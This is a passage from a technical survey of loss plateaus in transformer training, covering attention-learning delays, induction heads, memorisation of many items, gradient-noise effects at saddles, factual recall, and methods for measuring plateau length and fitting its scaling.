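wait ≈ √(π/2)·√d·T, or about 1.25·√d·T.

In simulations by Zucchet and colleagues, the time for the loss to fall to a fifth of its initial value followed 1.51·d^0.49·T^0.99. For d = 64 and T = 4,096, this fit gives about 43,700, compared with 41,100 from the estimate above.

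The attention weight changes very little during this time. Halfway through the wait, it has risen only from 1/T to 1.26/T. After 90% of the wait it is 3.9/T, which is still below 0.1% for T = 4,096.

The researchers also trained full transformers. In most of these runs the relevant token could be anywhere in the sequence, and an extra input feature marked it. The table compares the fitted growth of the plateau, including runs with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

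| Setting | Plateau length grows as | When T doubles | When d doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal model, gradient flow | d^0.49·T^0.99 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| One layer, one head, SGD | d^1.44·T^1.07 | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |
| One layer, one head, Adam | d^1.31·T^0.57 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Two layers, four heads, Adam | d^1.29·T^0.80 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Relevant token always in the same place, Adam | d^1.22·T^0.29 | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

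The exponent for context length therefore depends on the optimizer and on whether the relevant token moves. With SGD, the exponent was close to the theoretical value. Adam lowered it and shortened the plateau by a factor of almost 100 on the hardest versions of the task. When the relevant token stays in the same position, the network can use that position to find it, and context length matters much less.

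Growth was far steeper in an associative recall task. The context contains pairs of tokens, each a key followed by its value, and ends with one of the keys, for which the network has to output the matching value. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, a circuit that spans two layers. The earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token, and the later layer uses this to find what followed the current token last time. The number of steps to 5% accuracy grew as the 0.79th power of the vocabulary size and the 2.25th power of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs multiplied the number of steps by 4.8. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent is so high because two sparse attention patterns have to form together. The two patterns appeared at the same time, but no experiment varied only the number of patterns.

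### Repetition in the data

If the relevant token appears B times in the context, uniform attention gives it B times the weight, and the wait in the minimal model falls by a factor of B. Repeating a token across training examples also shortens the wait. If a fraction f of the examples have the same vector as their relevant token, W learns to process that vector early, which gives the attention scores a useful signal sooner. The wait then falls by a factor of √(f²d + (1 − f)²), or 1.8 for f = 0.1 and d = 256.

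On the recall task, repetition within the context made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast, as measured on test data without repetition. Too much repetition led to solutions that failed on that data. For instance, when the same key appears several times, the most frequent value in the context is often correct, so a network can score well without matching keys.

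### Longer contexts and less sparse patterns

Baherwani and colleagues designed two tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In the linear-map task, a transformer reads a row of random bits and outputs a second row of the same length. Each output bit is the parity of a few input bits selected by one row of a fixed binary matrix. Computing each output bit is therefore a sparse parity problem, a kind of problem that also delays learning in feed-forward networks. The standard setting has 16 input bits, and each output bit depends on three of them.

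A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this task in jumps. At each drop in the total loss, the network had learned one row of the matrix, so the loss on the corresponding output bit collapsed. Around one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads switched from attending roughly uniformly to attending to the input bits in that row. Different random seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

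Learning became harder as the number of input bits per output bit grew. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any pattern. With 16, patterns that used about half of the bits were the hardest, and when a pattern used eight bits, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. With 32, the model almost never learned within that time unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

The number of possible patterns follows a similar trend. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose all 32.

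In the other task, the cellular automaton, the correct pattern is always three neighbouring cells. Each cell has one of four colours, and each training sequence follows one of 256 update rules, which the model must infer from the earlier rows. Baherwani and colleagues defined the end of the plateau as the first step with a loss below 1.3. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.386.

With 16 rows per sequence, they doubled the row length repeatedly from 4 to 256 cells. The loss fell smoothly for short rows, but for long rows it plateaued for longer and then fell more abruptly. Because the number of tokens per batch stayed the same, longer rows also meant fewer sequences per batch. The smaller number of sequences is unlikely to explain the longer plateau, because biasing attention towards the correct cells removed the effect of row length.

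The number of rows had a less regular effect. The plateau was long with two rows, shortened as rows were added, and then lengthened again. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the initial shortening to the extra information about the rule, since two rows of 64 cells contain only 64 examples of it. The fixed loss threshold probably contributes too. With two rows, half of the cells are random, so the loss on the other half must fall by 0.17 to bring the average below 1.3. With 16 rows, a fall of 0.09 is enough.

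The number of rules and the number of times each rule was applied per row mostly had no effect on the plateau, except when the task became too hard to learn within 10,000 steps. The plateau's length in this task therefore depends more on context length than on the complexity of the computation.

More attention heads lowered the final loss on both tasks, possibly because each head searches for a pattern separately. However, Zucchet and colleagues found that doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. They did not retune the learning rate for each size. Their task also needs only one pattern, so extra heads may have helped less.

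### Outputs and hidden states on the plateau

Gopalani and Hu examined what a transformer computes before the loss drops. In their task of adding neighbouring numbers, the network quickly learned the first output, which is a copy of the first input, but got most of the other outputs wrong. In four-digit addition, it first learned the leading digit, which is the final carry and can only be 0 or 1. In the matrix-completion model of Gopalani and colleagues, the attention heads shifted to interpretable patterns when the model stopped merely copying the visible entries.

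The wrong outputs were repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of output tokens were identical to the token that followed. The hidden states at different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly parallel). Neither effect was present at initialisation.

The states became parallel only after the attention layer. This would happen if attention did not yet distinguish between tokens, because every position would then receive almost the same mixture. When Gopalani and Hu changed the task so that every output was the same token, the loss curve had no noticeable plateau.

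Large language models show similar signs early in training. In Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, the average similarity between hidden states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements do not show that slow attention learning causes these signs in large models.

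### Heads that learn one pattern after another

Several heads can also interfere with each other. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) trained one-layer transformers on sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12. These 12 positions form three groups of four, each with less influence than the one before.

With three heads, the ideal solution assigns one head to each group. But by step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head covered a different one. The loss fell in corresponding stages. When all groups were equally important, the network learned one group first and the other two together.

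Attention heads are interchangeable, like the hidden units of a committee machine. Yüksel and colleagues proved for a simplified model that heads that start ε apart stay close together for a time of at least order ln(1/ε). In experiments, smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. When the initial weights were zero, the heads never separated, and the network learned only one pattern. This plateau can occur even in a short context, because the delay comes from the similarity between heads.

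Dataset size can also determine how many stages appear. With 600 training sequences, the model gave very little weight to the least important group, even after it had begun to overfit. A plateau that never ends may therefore be due to too little data.

### In-context learning on Markov chains

In-context learning means using examples in the input to make predictions without changing the weights. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied it with Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer first learned to predict each state according to how often it had appeared in the context. The loss then stayed on a plateau until an induction head formed and the network began to base its predictions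 on the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

Two numbers describe the change. Let δ be the earlier layer's preference for the previous token, and β the later layer's preference for tokens that followed the current state. Each is of little use without the other, so the main term in the loss is proportional to the product βδ, as at a strict saddle. But two weak correlations in the data also push each number up on its own:

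- A state is slightly more likely than average to return after two steps, which raises δ at a rate of order 1/T.
- At positions that hold a likely successor of the current state, the current state is slightly over-represented among the preceding tokens. Position i contributes about 1/i to this effect, so the sum over the context raises β at a rate of order ln T/T.

Both rates are constant at first, which corresponds to the escape equation with q = 0. A smaller starting signal then hardly lengthens the wait, which scales as T/ln T. A network trained to predict at every position also learns from shorter contexts, and its wait scales as 2T/(ln T)². Doubling the context length T from 512 to 1,024 tokens would make the wait 1.8 times as long under the first scaling and 1.6 times as long under the second.

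Gibson and colleagues confirmed the T/ln T law in a simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without the feed-forward block in its first layer. To test the mechanism, they replaced the second-to-last state with a random one, which removed the correlation that raises δ. As predicted, δ then grew quadratically with training time instead of linearly. The law applies to SGD and to attention based on relative positions, but other optimisers or position encodings can change it.

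This growth is much slower than in the associative recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, even though both tasks require an induction head. A likely reason is that every state in the Markov chain keeps recurring, so a longer context contains more relevant tokens. In the recall task, only one pair is relevant however long the context is.

Whether the induction head forms depends on the number of different chains in the training data. With fewer than about 94 chains, the transformer memorised them instead. At 94 chains, the induction head formed early with some of the 64 random seeds and had not formed after 50,000 steps with the others.

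Gibson and colleagues explain this as a competition in which the circuit that predicts better early in training receives most of the gradient. They roughly doubled the threshold by slowing the induction circuit, and raised it tenfold by making memorisation easier. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* had earlier described a similar competition between an induction head and knowledge stored in the weights.

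### Ten seeds of the same language model

Chance also affects when skills appear in language models. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one test, the model read a string followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten models at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned to do this. At smaller sizes, some models had not learned it by the end of training at step 143,000.

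Among the models that succeeded, the larger ones did so earlier on average, but the training step at which they succeeded varied widely between seeds of the same size. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Three other tests gave similar results: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and identifying the indirect object of a sentence.

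To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention weights of one head at a time from the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. They then selected the 16 heads with the largest effect. Inserting the attention weights of all 16 together recovered most of the improvement.

This is direct evidence that attention was the last missing part. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the plateau, because the checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart and the earlier model may already have had everything else it needed. The inserted attention weights also depend on what other parts of the later model computed from the prompt.

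The timing also varied between prompts for the same skill. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance. A single prompt is therefore a rough measure of when a model acquires a skill. The advantage of larger models is also hard to attribute to one factor, because Pythia models of different sizes also differ in depth, width and number of heads.

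### How much of the wait is due to attention

The strongest evidence that attention is the bottleneck comes from experiments that supply part of the solution in advance. Gopalani and Hu fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their final values and retrained the remaining layers from scratch. Training was much faster, and the plateau disappeared. The plateau remained when they fixed the feed-forward layer, or the embeddings and output layer. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 also sped up learning, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed it.

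These experiments used linear attention, which has no softmax, so a plateau can occur without it. A slow start is plausible with or without softmax, because when all weights are small, the query and key weights enter ordinary softmax attention only at fourth order in the weights.

Zucchet and colleagues' minimal model shows why the two kinds of help have such different effects. The table gives approximate waits for d = 64, calculated from their equations.

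| What training has to learn | T = 4,096 | T = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and W | 41,000 | 82,000 |
| Attention only | 4,100 | 8,200 |
| W only | 50 | 50 |

Supplying the correct W makes the wait ten times shorter, but the wait still doubles when the context length T doubles. If the correct attention is supplied instead, the wait no longer depends on T. The wait therefore grows with T because the model has to learn the attention, although this learning is slow partly because W provides no useful signal at first.

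However, correct attention also identifies the relevant tokens, which can be hard for any architecture to find. On the linear-map task, biasing attention towards the correct bits made learning almost immediate, but it also solved the search problem that is central to sparse parity.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using learned weights that do not depend on the input. It learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer, and was the only architecture they tested that made progress with 32 bits. It did worse than the transformer on the cellular automaton, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately at every position. The time needed to find the relevant tokens therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

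Restricting attention to fewer tokens does not always help either. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* reports that models with sparse attention converge faster when the input determines which tokens a layer can use, but not when the selection is fixed in advance.

Some plateaus have more to do with reasoning about the tokens than with finding them. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a transformer of about 2 million parameters on a game in which potions change the properties of stones. Each game has eight possible stones, and the context shows what most of the potions do. The model had to predict the effect of a missing pair of potions, which connects two groups of four stones.

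By about epoch 100, the model always chose one of the eight stones in the context. By about epoch 240, it could pick the right stone within the correct group, but it chose the correct group only about half the time. It learned to choose the group by about epoch 320. The last plateau thus came from failing to infer the correct group, after the model had already learned to use much of the context.

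In another version, the context examples showed only the combined effect of several potions, and the model had to work out what a single potion does. Longer combinations delayed the later stages of learning. When the examples showed single potions and the question combined several, the number of potions in the question made little difference. Input length also varied between these versions, so Saha and colleagues' results do not fully separate the effect of harder inference from that of a longer context.

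## Transformers that must store many separate items

A transformer may also have to store many separate items in its weights, such as facts about different people. The system size is then the number of items, D, and each input can stay short. With more items, each one appears less often in training, so a plateau can lengthen even if no single item becomes harder. In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) tested this with a task in which D and the number of possible answers to each question can be varied independently.

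### A task with a selector

Each example starts with a random six-character base string. Every base string has F possible four-character answers, and a two-character selector determines which one is correct. With F = 20, for instance, the same base string occurs in 20 examples, each with its own selector and answer. With n base strings, the model must learn D = n·F examples.

A model that ignores the selector can at best give each of the F answers a probability of 1/F, which gives a loss of exactly ln F, while a model that uses it can reach zero loss. Sahasrabudhe trained a four-layer transformer with four heads per layer and about 600,000 parameters. The standard settings were AdamW (Adam with weight decay), batches of 128 examples and a learning rate of 0.001.

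In every run with more than one answer per string, the loss fell to about ln F within a few hundred steps, stayed there, and later dropped sharply to almost zero. For F between 3 and 36, the plateau loss averaged 1.01 times ln F.

### What sets the plateau's length

Adding answers to a fixed number of base strings raises both F, the number of answers per string, and D, the total number of items. To separate their effects, Sahasrabudhe held D at 10,000 and varied F from 5 to 36, which reduced the number of base strings from 2,000 to about 278. The plateau, measured from the start of training until the loss fell below half of ln F, lasted about 1,600 steps in every case. With D = 20,000 it lasted about 3,950 steps, again with no clear dependence on F. The plateau's length therefore depends on D, while F sets the loss at which it occurs.

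The table shows four of the ten sizes in the main sweep, which used 1,000 base strings. The last column follows from the batch size.

| Items D | Plateau height ln F | Wait in steps | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.10 | 450 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 2.30 | 1,850 | 24 |
| 20,000 | 3.00 | 3,950 | 25 |
| 36,000 | 3.58 | 8,750 | 31 |

The fitted wait grows as D^1.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 1.31 for the exponent, so doubling D multiplies the wait by about 2.3. This is faster than the linear growth that would occur if every item needed a fixed number of presentations. Sahasrabudhe does not explain the difference.

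Storing the pairs does not seem to explain it. In a reversed version of the task, the model read an answer and had to produce its base string, which involves no ambiguity. This took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long as the selector task, but the time grew only as about D^0.8 over four sizes.

The value 1.19 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. The wait includes the initial fall to the plateau, which affects the smallest D most. Subtracting 200 steps from every wait would raise the fitted exponent to about 1.4. A separate comparison of architectures, also with 1,000 base strings, gave 1.70 for transformers, 1.62 for gated feed-forward networks and 1.47 for recurrent networks, so the plateau does not require attention. All these exponents are above 1, but the exact power of D is still uncertain.

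Most results also come from a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation was 22% to 71% of the mean. Even at the standard settings, the waits reported for F = 20 in different experiments range from 3,200 to about 8,700 steps.

The sweep varies D by little more than a factor of ten and uses only one model size. Model size may well matter, because Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that larger transformers memorise random binary sequences after fewer repetitions.

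### Changes inside the model during the wait

To detect early progress, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples in a batch. Shuffling changes the loss only if the model has begun to use the selectors. On average, the shuffled loss rose clearly above the normal loss about halfway through the plateau.

The model also learned all the base strings together. Sahasrabudhe followed 200 of them and counted a string as solved when the model got more than 80% of its answers right. The table shows the run with F = 20, where guessing among the candidates is right 5% of the time.

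| Share of the wait elapsed | Average accuracy | Strings solved |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 8% | 0% |
| 73% | 19% | 0% |
| 96% | 51% | 1.5% |
| 149% | 87% | 87% |

Near the end of the wait, average accuracy was 51%, but almost no strings were solved. If the model had learned the strings one at a time, about half would have been solved by then. The even progress across strings points to a shared mechanism for reading the selector. The speed of the transition is weaker evidence. The share of solved strings rose from 5% to 80% in about half the length of the wait, while strings learned independently, with learning times that varied by 30%, would need only about three-quarters of it.

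Switching off attention heads one at a time roughly located this mechanism. In the middle of the transition with F = 20, removing one first-layer head raised the loss by 1.72, compared with 1.07 for the next most important head. With F = 10, however, all four first-layer heads mattered about equally. The evidence that the mechanism is in the first layer is therefore stronger than the evidence that a single head does the selecting.

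The Hessian had a negative eigenvalue throughout the plateau, so the model was near a saddle and not in a local minimum. With F = 20, this eigenvalue was about −0.005 at a representative checkpoint, while the largest positive one was about 2.8. The weights moved almost at random on the plateau, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04 between successive changes. At the transition, the similarity jumped to about 0.8 as the weights began to move steadily in one direction.

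The eigenvalue does not directly give the waiting time. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of −0.005, the signal would take 200,000 steps to grow by a factor of e. The actual waits were far shorter, presumably because AdamW rescales the step for each weight.

### Gradient noise that delays escape

In Sahasrabudhe's experiments, more gradient noise coincided with a longer plateau, even though random perturbations can help gradient descent leave a saddle. Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 at a fixed batch size lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. At 0.005, the model did not escape the plateau.

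A higher learning rate increases the step size as well as the noise. Larger steps should normally shorten a plateau, as they do in the soft committee machine, so the step size alone does not easily explain the delay. Large steps could still make training unstable along the steep directions, even without sampling noise.

Runs with three seeds only partly support the idea that higher learning rates lengthen the wait. With 20,000 items, raising the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.003 increased the average wait from 5,750 to 30,300 steps. With 5,000 or 10,000 items, the average wait did not rise consistently at learning rates above the standard one.

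Changing the batch size avoids the problem of step size but changes the amount of data in each step. These runs used F = 20 and the standard learning rate:

| Batch size | Wait in steps | Wait in examples |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The number of steps fell by a factor of 23 as the batch size grew, whereas it would not depend on batch size if training followed the exact average gradient. Most of the difference disappears when training is measured in examples, as we would expect if the model mainly needed enough data to average out the noise. The extra delay at a batch size of 32 is a factor of 1.8, measured with one seed, so the learning-rate runs are the main evidence that noise does more than increase the amount of data needed.

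*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains how noise can hold training at a saddle. At some saddles, the gradient and the noise along the escape direction both vanish, so nothing pushes the weights away. Near such a saddle, each batch multiplies the weights' displacement along that direction by a random factor.

Suppose half of the batches multiply the signal by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. But one batch of each kind multiplies the signal by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the signal shrinks towards zero over many steps. With a learning rate one fifth as large, the factors become 1.1 and 0.92. Their product is 1.012, so the signal grows and the model escapes the plateau.

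In general, let −c be the average curvature along the escape direction and s the mean squared curvature across batches. For a small learning rate η, the logarithm of the signal grows per step by about

ηc − ½η²s.

The saddle attracts training when η is above 2c/s. Below that limit, the wait is shortest near η = c/s and lengthens on either side. Smaller batches increase s and so lower the limit. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) likewise finds that the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines whether noise attracts training to a simpler solution. According to *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023), optimisers like Adam can also converge to such saddles.

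Sahasrabudhe's results fit this account, including the failure at high learning rates, but Sahasrabudhe did not measure whether the noise vanishes along the escape direction. Sahasrabudhe suggests that the noise may instead act mostly along the steep directions and so rarely push the model towards the exit. Noise can also slow a network down without trapping it. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that stochastic gradient descent passed through the same stages as gradient descent but took longer to learn each mode.

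The limit on the learning rate may also inflate the exponent for D. The highest rate tested at which all three seeds escaped within 50,000 steps fell from 0.01 with 5,000 items to 0.001 with 36,000. The main sweep kept the rate at 0.001, so its largest runs were close to the limit, where plateaus become especially long. Growth might be closer to linear if the learning rate were retuned for each D.

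### Seven explanations tested

Sahasrabudhe compared seven possible explanations with the results and rejected six of them.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling gradients set the wait | Wait grows in proportion to the number of groups | Exponent about 0.02 | Rejected |
| The model must cross a barrier | More noise speeds up escape | 3.6 times slower at high learning rates; 1.8 times as many examples with small batches | Rejected |
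| The model learns groups one by one | Many groups solved halfway through the wait | None solved | Rejected |
| Label noise breaks the symmetry | Wrong labels speed up escape | 16 times slower with 20% wrong labels | Rejected, with a confound |
| Ambiguity sets the wait | Wait grows with F at fixed D | Exponent −0.004 | Rejected |
| A linear network is enough | A two-layer linear network escapes | Loss still at ln F after 30,000 steps | Rejected |
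| Curvature depends on ambiguity | Ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue grows with F | About 10,000 for every F | Inconclusive |

The evidence against ambiguity and group-by-group learning is the most convincing, because the measurements test both explanations directly. The label-noise test is weaker because wrong labels both add noise and make the selector less informative, and either effect could cause the delay.

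The linear network provides little evidence about escape from the plateau, since it cannot represent the required interaction between base string and selector. For such a network, ln F is the lowest achievable loss, not a plateau. The first result in the table shows only that the number of groups does not control how long the plateau lasts. It does not rule out cancellation within each group, which Sahasrabudhe uses to explain why gradients are so small on the plateau.

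### Factual recall

Learning facts about people produces a similar plateau. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The biographies varied in wording and sentence order, and the researchers tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person.

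The loss on the attributes quickly fell to the level achieved by predicting each value from its overall frequency, without using any information about individuals. That level is about 6.8 per attribute for this dataset's lists of values, regardless of the number of people. The loss then stayed on a plateau whose length in steps was almost proportional to the number of people, in a sweep from 4,000 to 256,000 people with five seeds per setting. This range is wider than Sahasrabudhe's, and the researchers tuned the learning rate at each size.

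Zucchet and colleagues take the linear growth as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. But a saddle can produce linear growth too. The 2024 paper *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* analyses a simplified transformer that combines a subject, such as France, with a relation, such as "capital", to find the answer. When subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model first learns which answers fit the relation. It then names a random capital for France, and the loss stays on a plateau until the model learns the subjects.

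Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, calculated how long this takes with S subjects and R relations. Let α be the strength of the link from a subject to its answers, and β the attention that the subject receives. While both are small, gradient flow gives

dα/dt ≈ β/(S√R) and dβ/dt ≈ α/(S√R).

This is the escape equation with q = 1 and c = 1/(S√R). Each subject appears in one of every S examples, so doubling the number of subjects halves the rate and roughly doubles the wait. Learning the relations takes a time of about R√S, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 64,000 people and six attributes, the model would learn the relations about 100 times sooner than the subjects, which fits the short first phase in the biography experiments.

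The optimiser can change the gradient-flow result. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all its directions have equal strength. With an idealised version of Muon, both learning times grow as (SR)^(1/4), so doubling the number of subjects lengthens them by only about 19%. With an idealised version of Adam, the order of learning depends on how the model encodes the tokens. The gradient-flow result therefore does not directly predict the outcome of the biography experiments, which used AdamW.

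The plateau also depends on attention. When Zucchet and colleagues retrained the model with attention patterns copied from a model that had already left the plateau, the plateau disappeared. Once the model has learned to attend to names, it can use the same mechanism for every person, so training on a few people could shorten the plateau for everyone.

### Uneven data and rare names

To test this, the researchers varied how often each person appeared, making the i-th person's frequency proportional to i^(−a). The plateau was shortest for a between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size, although it still lengthened with the number of people. With a = 0.7 and 64,000 people, the most frequent 1% account for about 23% of the biographies, while the rarest person appears about a third as often as under equal sampling. The model leaves the plateau sooner than under equal sampling but learns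 the rare people more slowly. More extreme imbalance lengthened the plateau again, probably because the model overfitted the most frequent people.

Changing the distribution during training can avoid much of this trade-off. In one experiment with 128,000 people, a model trained first on a subset and then on everyone reached 94.9% accuracy. A control model trained only on 83,000 people learned them almost perfectly, but this amounts to only 63% of the full population. So the gain from starting small does not come simply from having fewer people to learn.

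Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trace the plateau to differences in how often tokens occur. They trained a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 people, with 100 sentence templates per attribute. Each template appears in about one biography in 100, but each person in only one in 100,000. In their theory, the associations of template tokens converge before those of the subject's name have changed much. A correct answer needs both, so the slowest tokens determine when accuracy rises.

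Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers during the plateau with those after training. Answers to the same template were more alike during the plateau, which suggests that they depended mostly on the template and little on the name. This supports their description of the plateau, but they did not vary token frequency while holding everything else fixed. The theory assumes a one-layer model whose attention changes much more slowly than its stored associations. It does not predict how the plateau's length grows with the number of people.

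*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that when biographies make up a small part of a dataset of mostly web text, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows exponentially, or even faster, with the inverse of the biographies' share. Frequency alone cannot explain this growth, because halving the share would then only double the number of steps. The near-linear law for biographies alone may therefore greatly underestimate the time a language model needs to learn rare facts from mixed text.

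## Measuring plateau length and fitting its growth with size

The scaling laws in the eight cases rest on different definitions of a plateau, different units and different ways of handling runs that never escaped. These choices can change a fitted exponent as much as a change of mechanism would. A procedure that keeps them under control has five steps:

1. Train several random seeds at each of at least four sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale.
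2. Find the start and end of the plateau in each run separately, then repeat this with a second detection rule.
3. State the unit of length, and keep the numbers needed to convert it.
4. Take the median at each size, counting the runs that never escaped.
5. Fit the competing laws to the smaller sizes and compare their predictions for the largest.

### Rules for finding the two ends

Yoshida and Okada's rule requires the logarithm of the loss to fall at less than half its final speed during a plateau. The rule works at any loss value, so it can find plateaus that are too low to see on an ordinary plot. The run must be long enough to show the final speed. The rule fails when the loss ends in a power-law decline, because the logarithm then falls ever more slowly and never reaches a final speed.

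Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026), in *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, identify plateaus by checking whether the loss stays near a known value. They studied a training method that sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random weights. Their networks first learned how common each class was, then stalled at the loss of a predictor that ignores its input. They count a run as on a plateau if its smoothed loss stays within 3% of that value for at least 50 steps while its accuracy stays near chance. The plateau ends when the loss drops below 90% of the value.

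The band rule keeps the initial descent out of the measurement, but it misses plateaus shorter than 50 steps, which are most likely in small systems. Counting only the longest plateaus in small systems makes growth with size look weaker than it is. The rule found a plateau in 78 of 144 runs in the main comparison.

Many studies measure plateau length as the time from the start of training until the loss crosses a threshold. Zucchet and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the initial loss for most of their attention experiments. They raised it to 80% for transformers trained with tokens repeated across examples, because learning speed after the plateau varied widely in those runs and would have affected the measurement. For associative recall, they used a threshold of 5% accuracy because the loss from random guessing depends on vocabulary size.

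A badly placed loss threshold can completely hide a trend. In the committee machine with three hidden units, the loss falls by about 96% before the plateau begins, so the time to reach 20% of the initial loss would not include the plateau or its ln d growth.

The threshold can also change a fitted exponent. Suppose the useful signal starts at 1/√d and grows exponentially at rate 1, and the drop in loss is proportional to the square of the signal until the signal reaches 1.

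| Exit | Wait, d = 100 | Wait, d = 1,000 | Growth | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the drop | 1.15 | 2.30 | 2.0 times | 0.30 |
| Whole drop | 2.30 | 3.45 | 1.5 times | 0.18 |

The wait is 1.15 longer at d = 1,000 under both rules, so both give the same slope against ln d. But the ratio of the waits differs between the rules, so they give different power-law exponents.

Whether a change shortens or lengthens the plateau can depend on the measure. When Reddy and colleagues subtracted the average error from each batch before sending it to the hidden layers, the loss took 1,898 steps to fall below their 90% threshold and stay there, compared with 531 without the change. But the network reached 50% accuracy after 370 steps instead of 690. It learned to distinguish the classes sooner but fit the class frequencies more slowly, which kept the loss high.

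Trying several thresholds is therefore an easy and useful check. Sahasrabudhe varied the threshold from 30% to 70% of the plateau's height, and the exponent in the D^1.19 fit changed by less than 0.1. This check does not test the choice of when to start timing, and the measured time included the initial descent.

In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained networks from 50 random starts per task and marked the earliest points at which the loss in any run had changed by 1% and by 5%. This suits Kumar's aim of showing what networks learn before any of them escapes the plateau. The earliest run is a poor choice for fitting a scaling law, because its time gets earlier as seeds are added.

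Averaging loss curves before measuring them causes a similar problem. If three seeds drop abruptly after 2,000, 3,000 and 8,000 steps, their average loss falls by a third of the plateau's height each time. A threshold at 90% of that height then gives a plateau length of 2,000 steps, and one at 20% gives 8,000.

Checkpoint spacing also limits precision. Baherwani and colleagues estimated when the Pythia models learned each skill by taking the midpoint between two checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of training. The estimate can be off by up to 500 steps, which is a third of the training time before a skill learned at step 1,500 but only 0.5% for one learned at step 100,000.

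### Choosing a unit

The growth law for plateau length can depend on the unit of measurement. A plateau that lasts ln d when measured in samples divided by d lasts d·ln d when measured in samples. The table uses this example and assumes that batch size does not change the number of samples needed.

| Unit | Law | Growth from d = 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples divided by d | ln d | 1.5 times |
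| Samples | d·ln d | 15 times |
| Steps, fixed batch size | d·ln d | 15 times |
| Steps, batch size proportional to d | ln d | 1.5 times |

Yoshida and Okada compared d = 10⁵ with d = 10⁷ and described the plateau at d = 10⁷ as slightly longer. They measured time in steps divided by d. Logarithmic growth would lengthen the plateau by a factor of 1.4 in that unit, or 140 in steps.

For language models, the choice of unit for plateau length is often between steps, tokens and sequences. Baherwani and colleagues used a fixed number of tokens per batch. In that setup, if doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau in steps, it also doubles the plateau in tokens but leaves it unchanged in sequences, because each batch holds half as many. When the size is the number of stored items, D, plateau length can also be measured in passes through the data. At a fixed batch size, a plateau that grows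 as D^1.19 in steps grows only as D^0.19 in passes.

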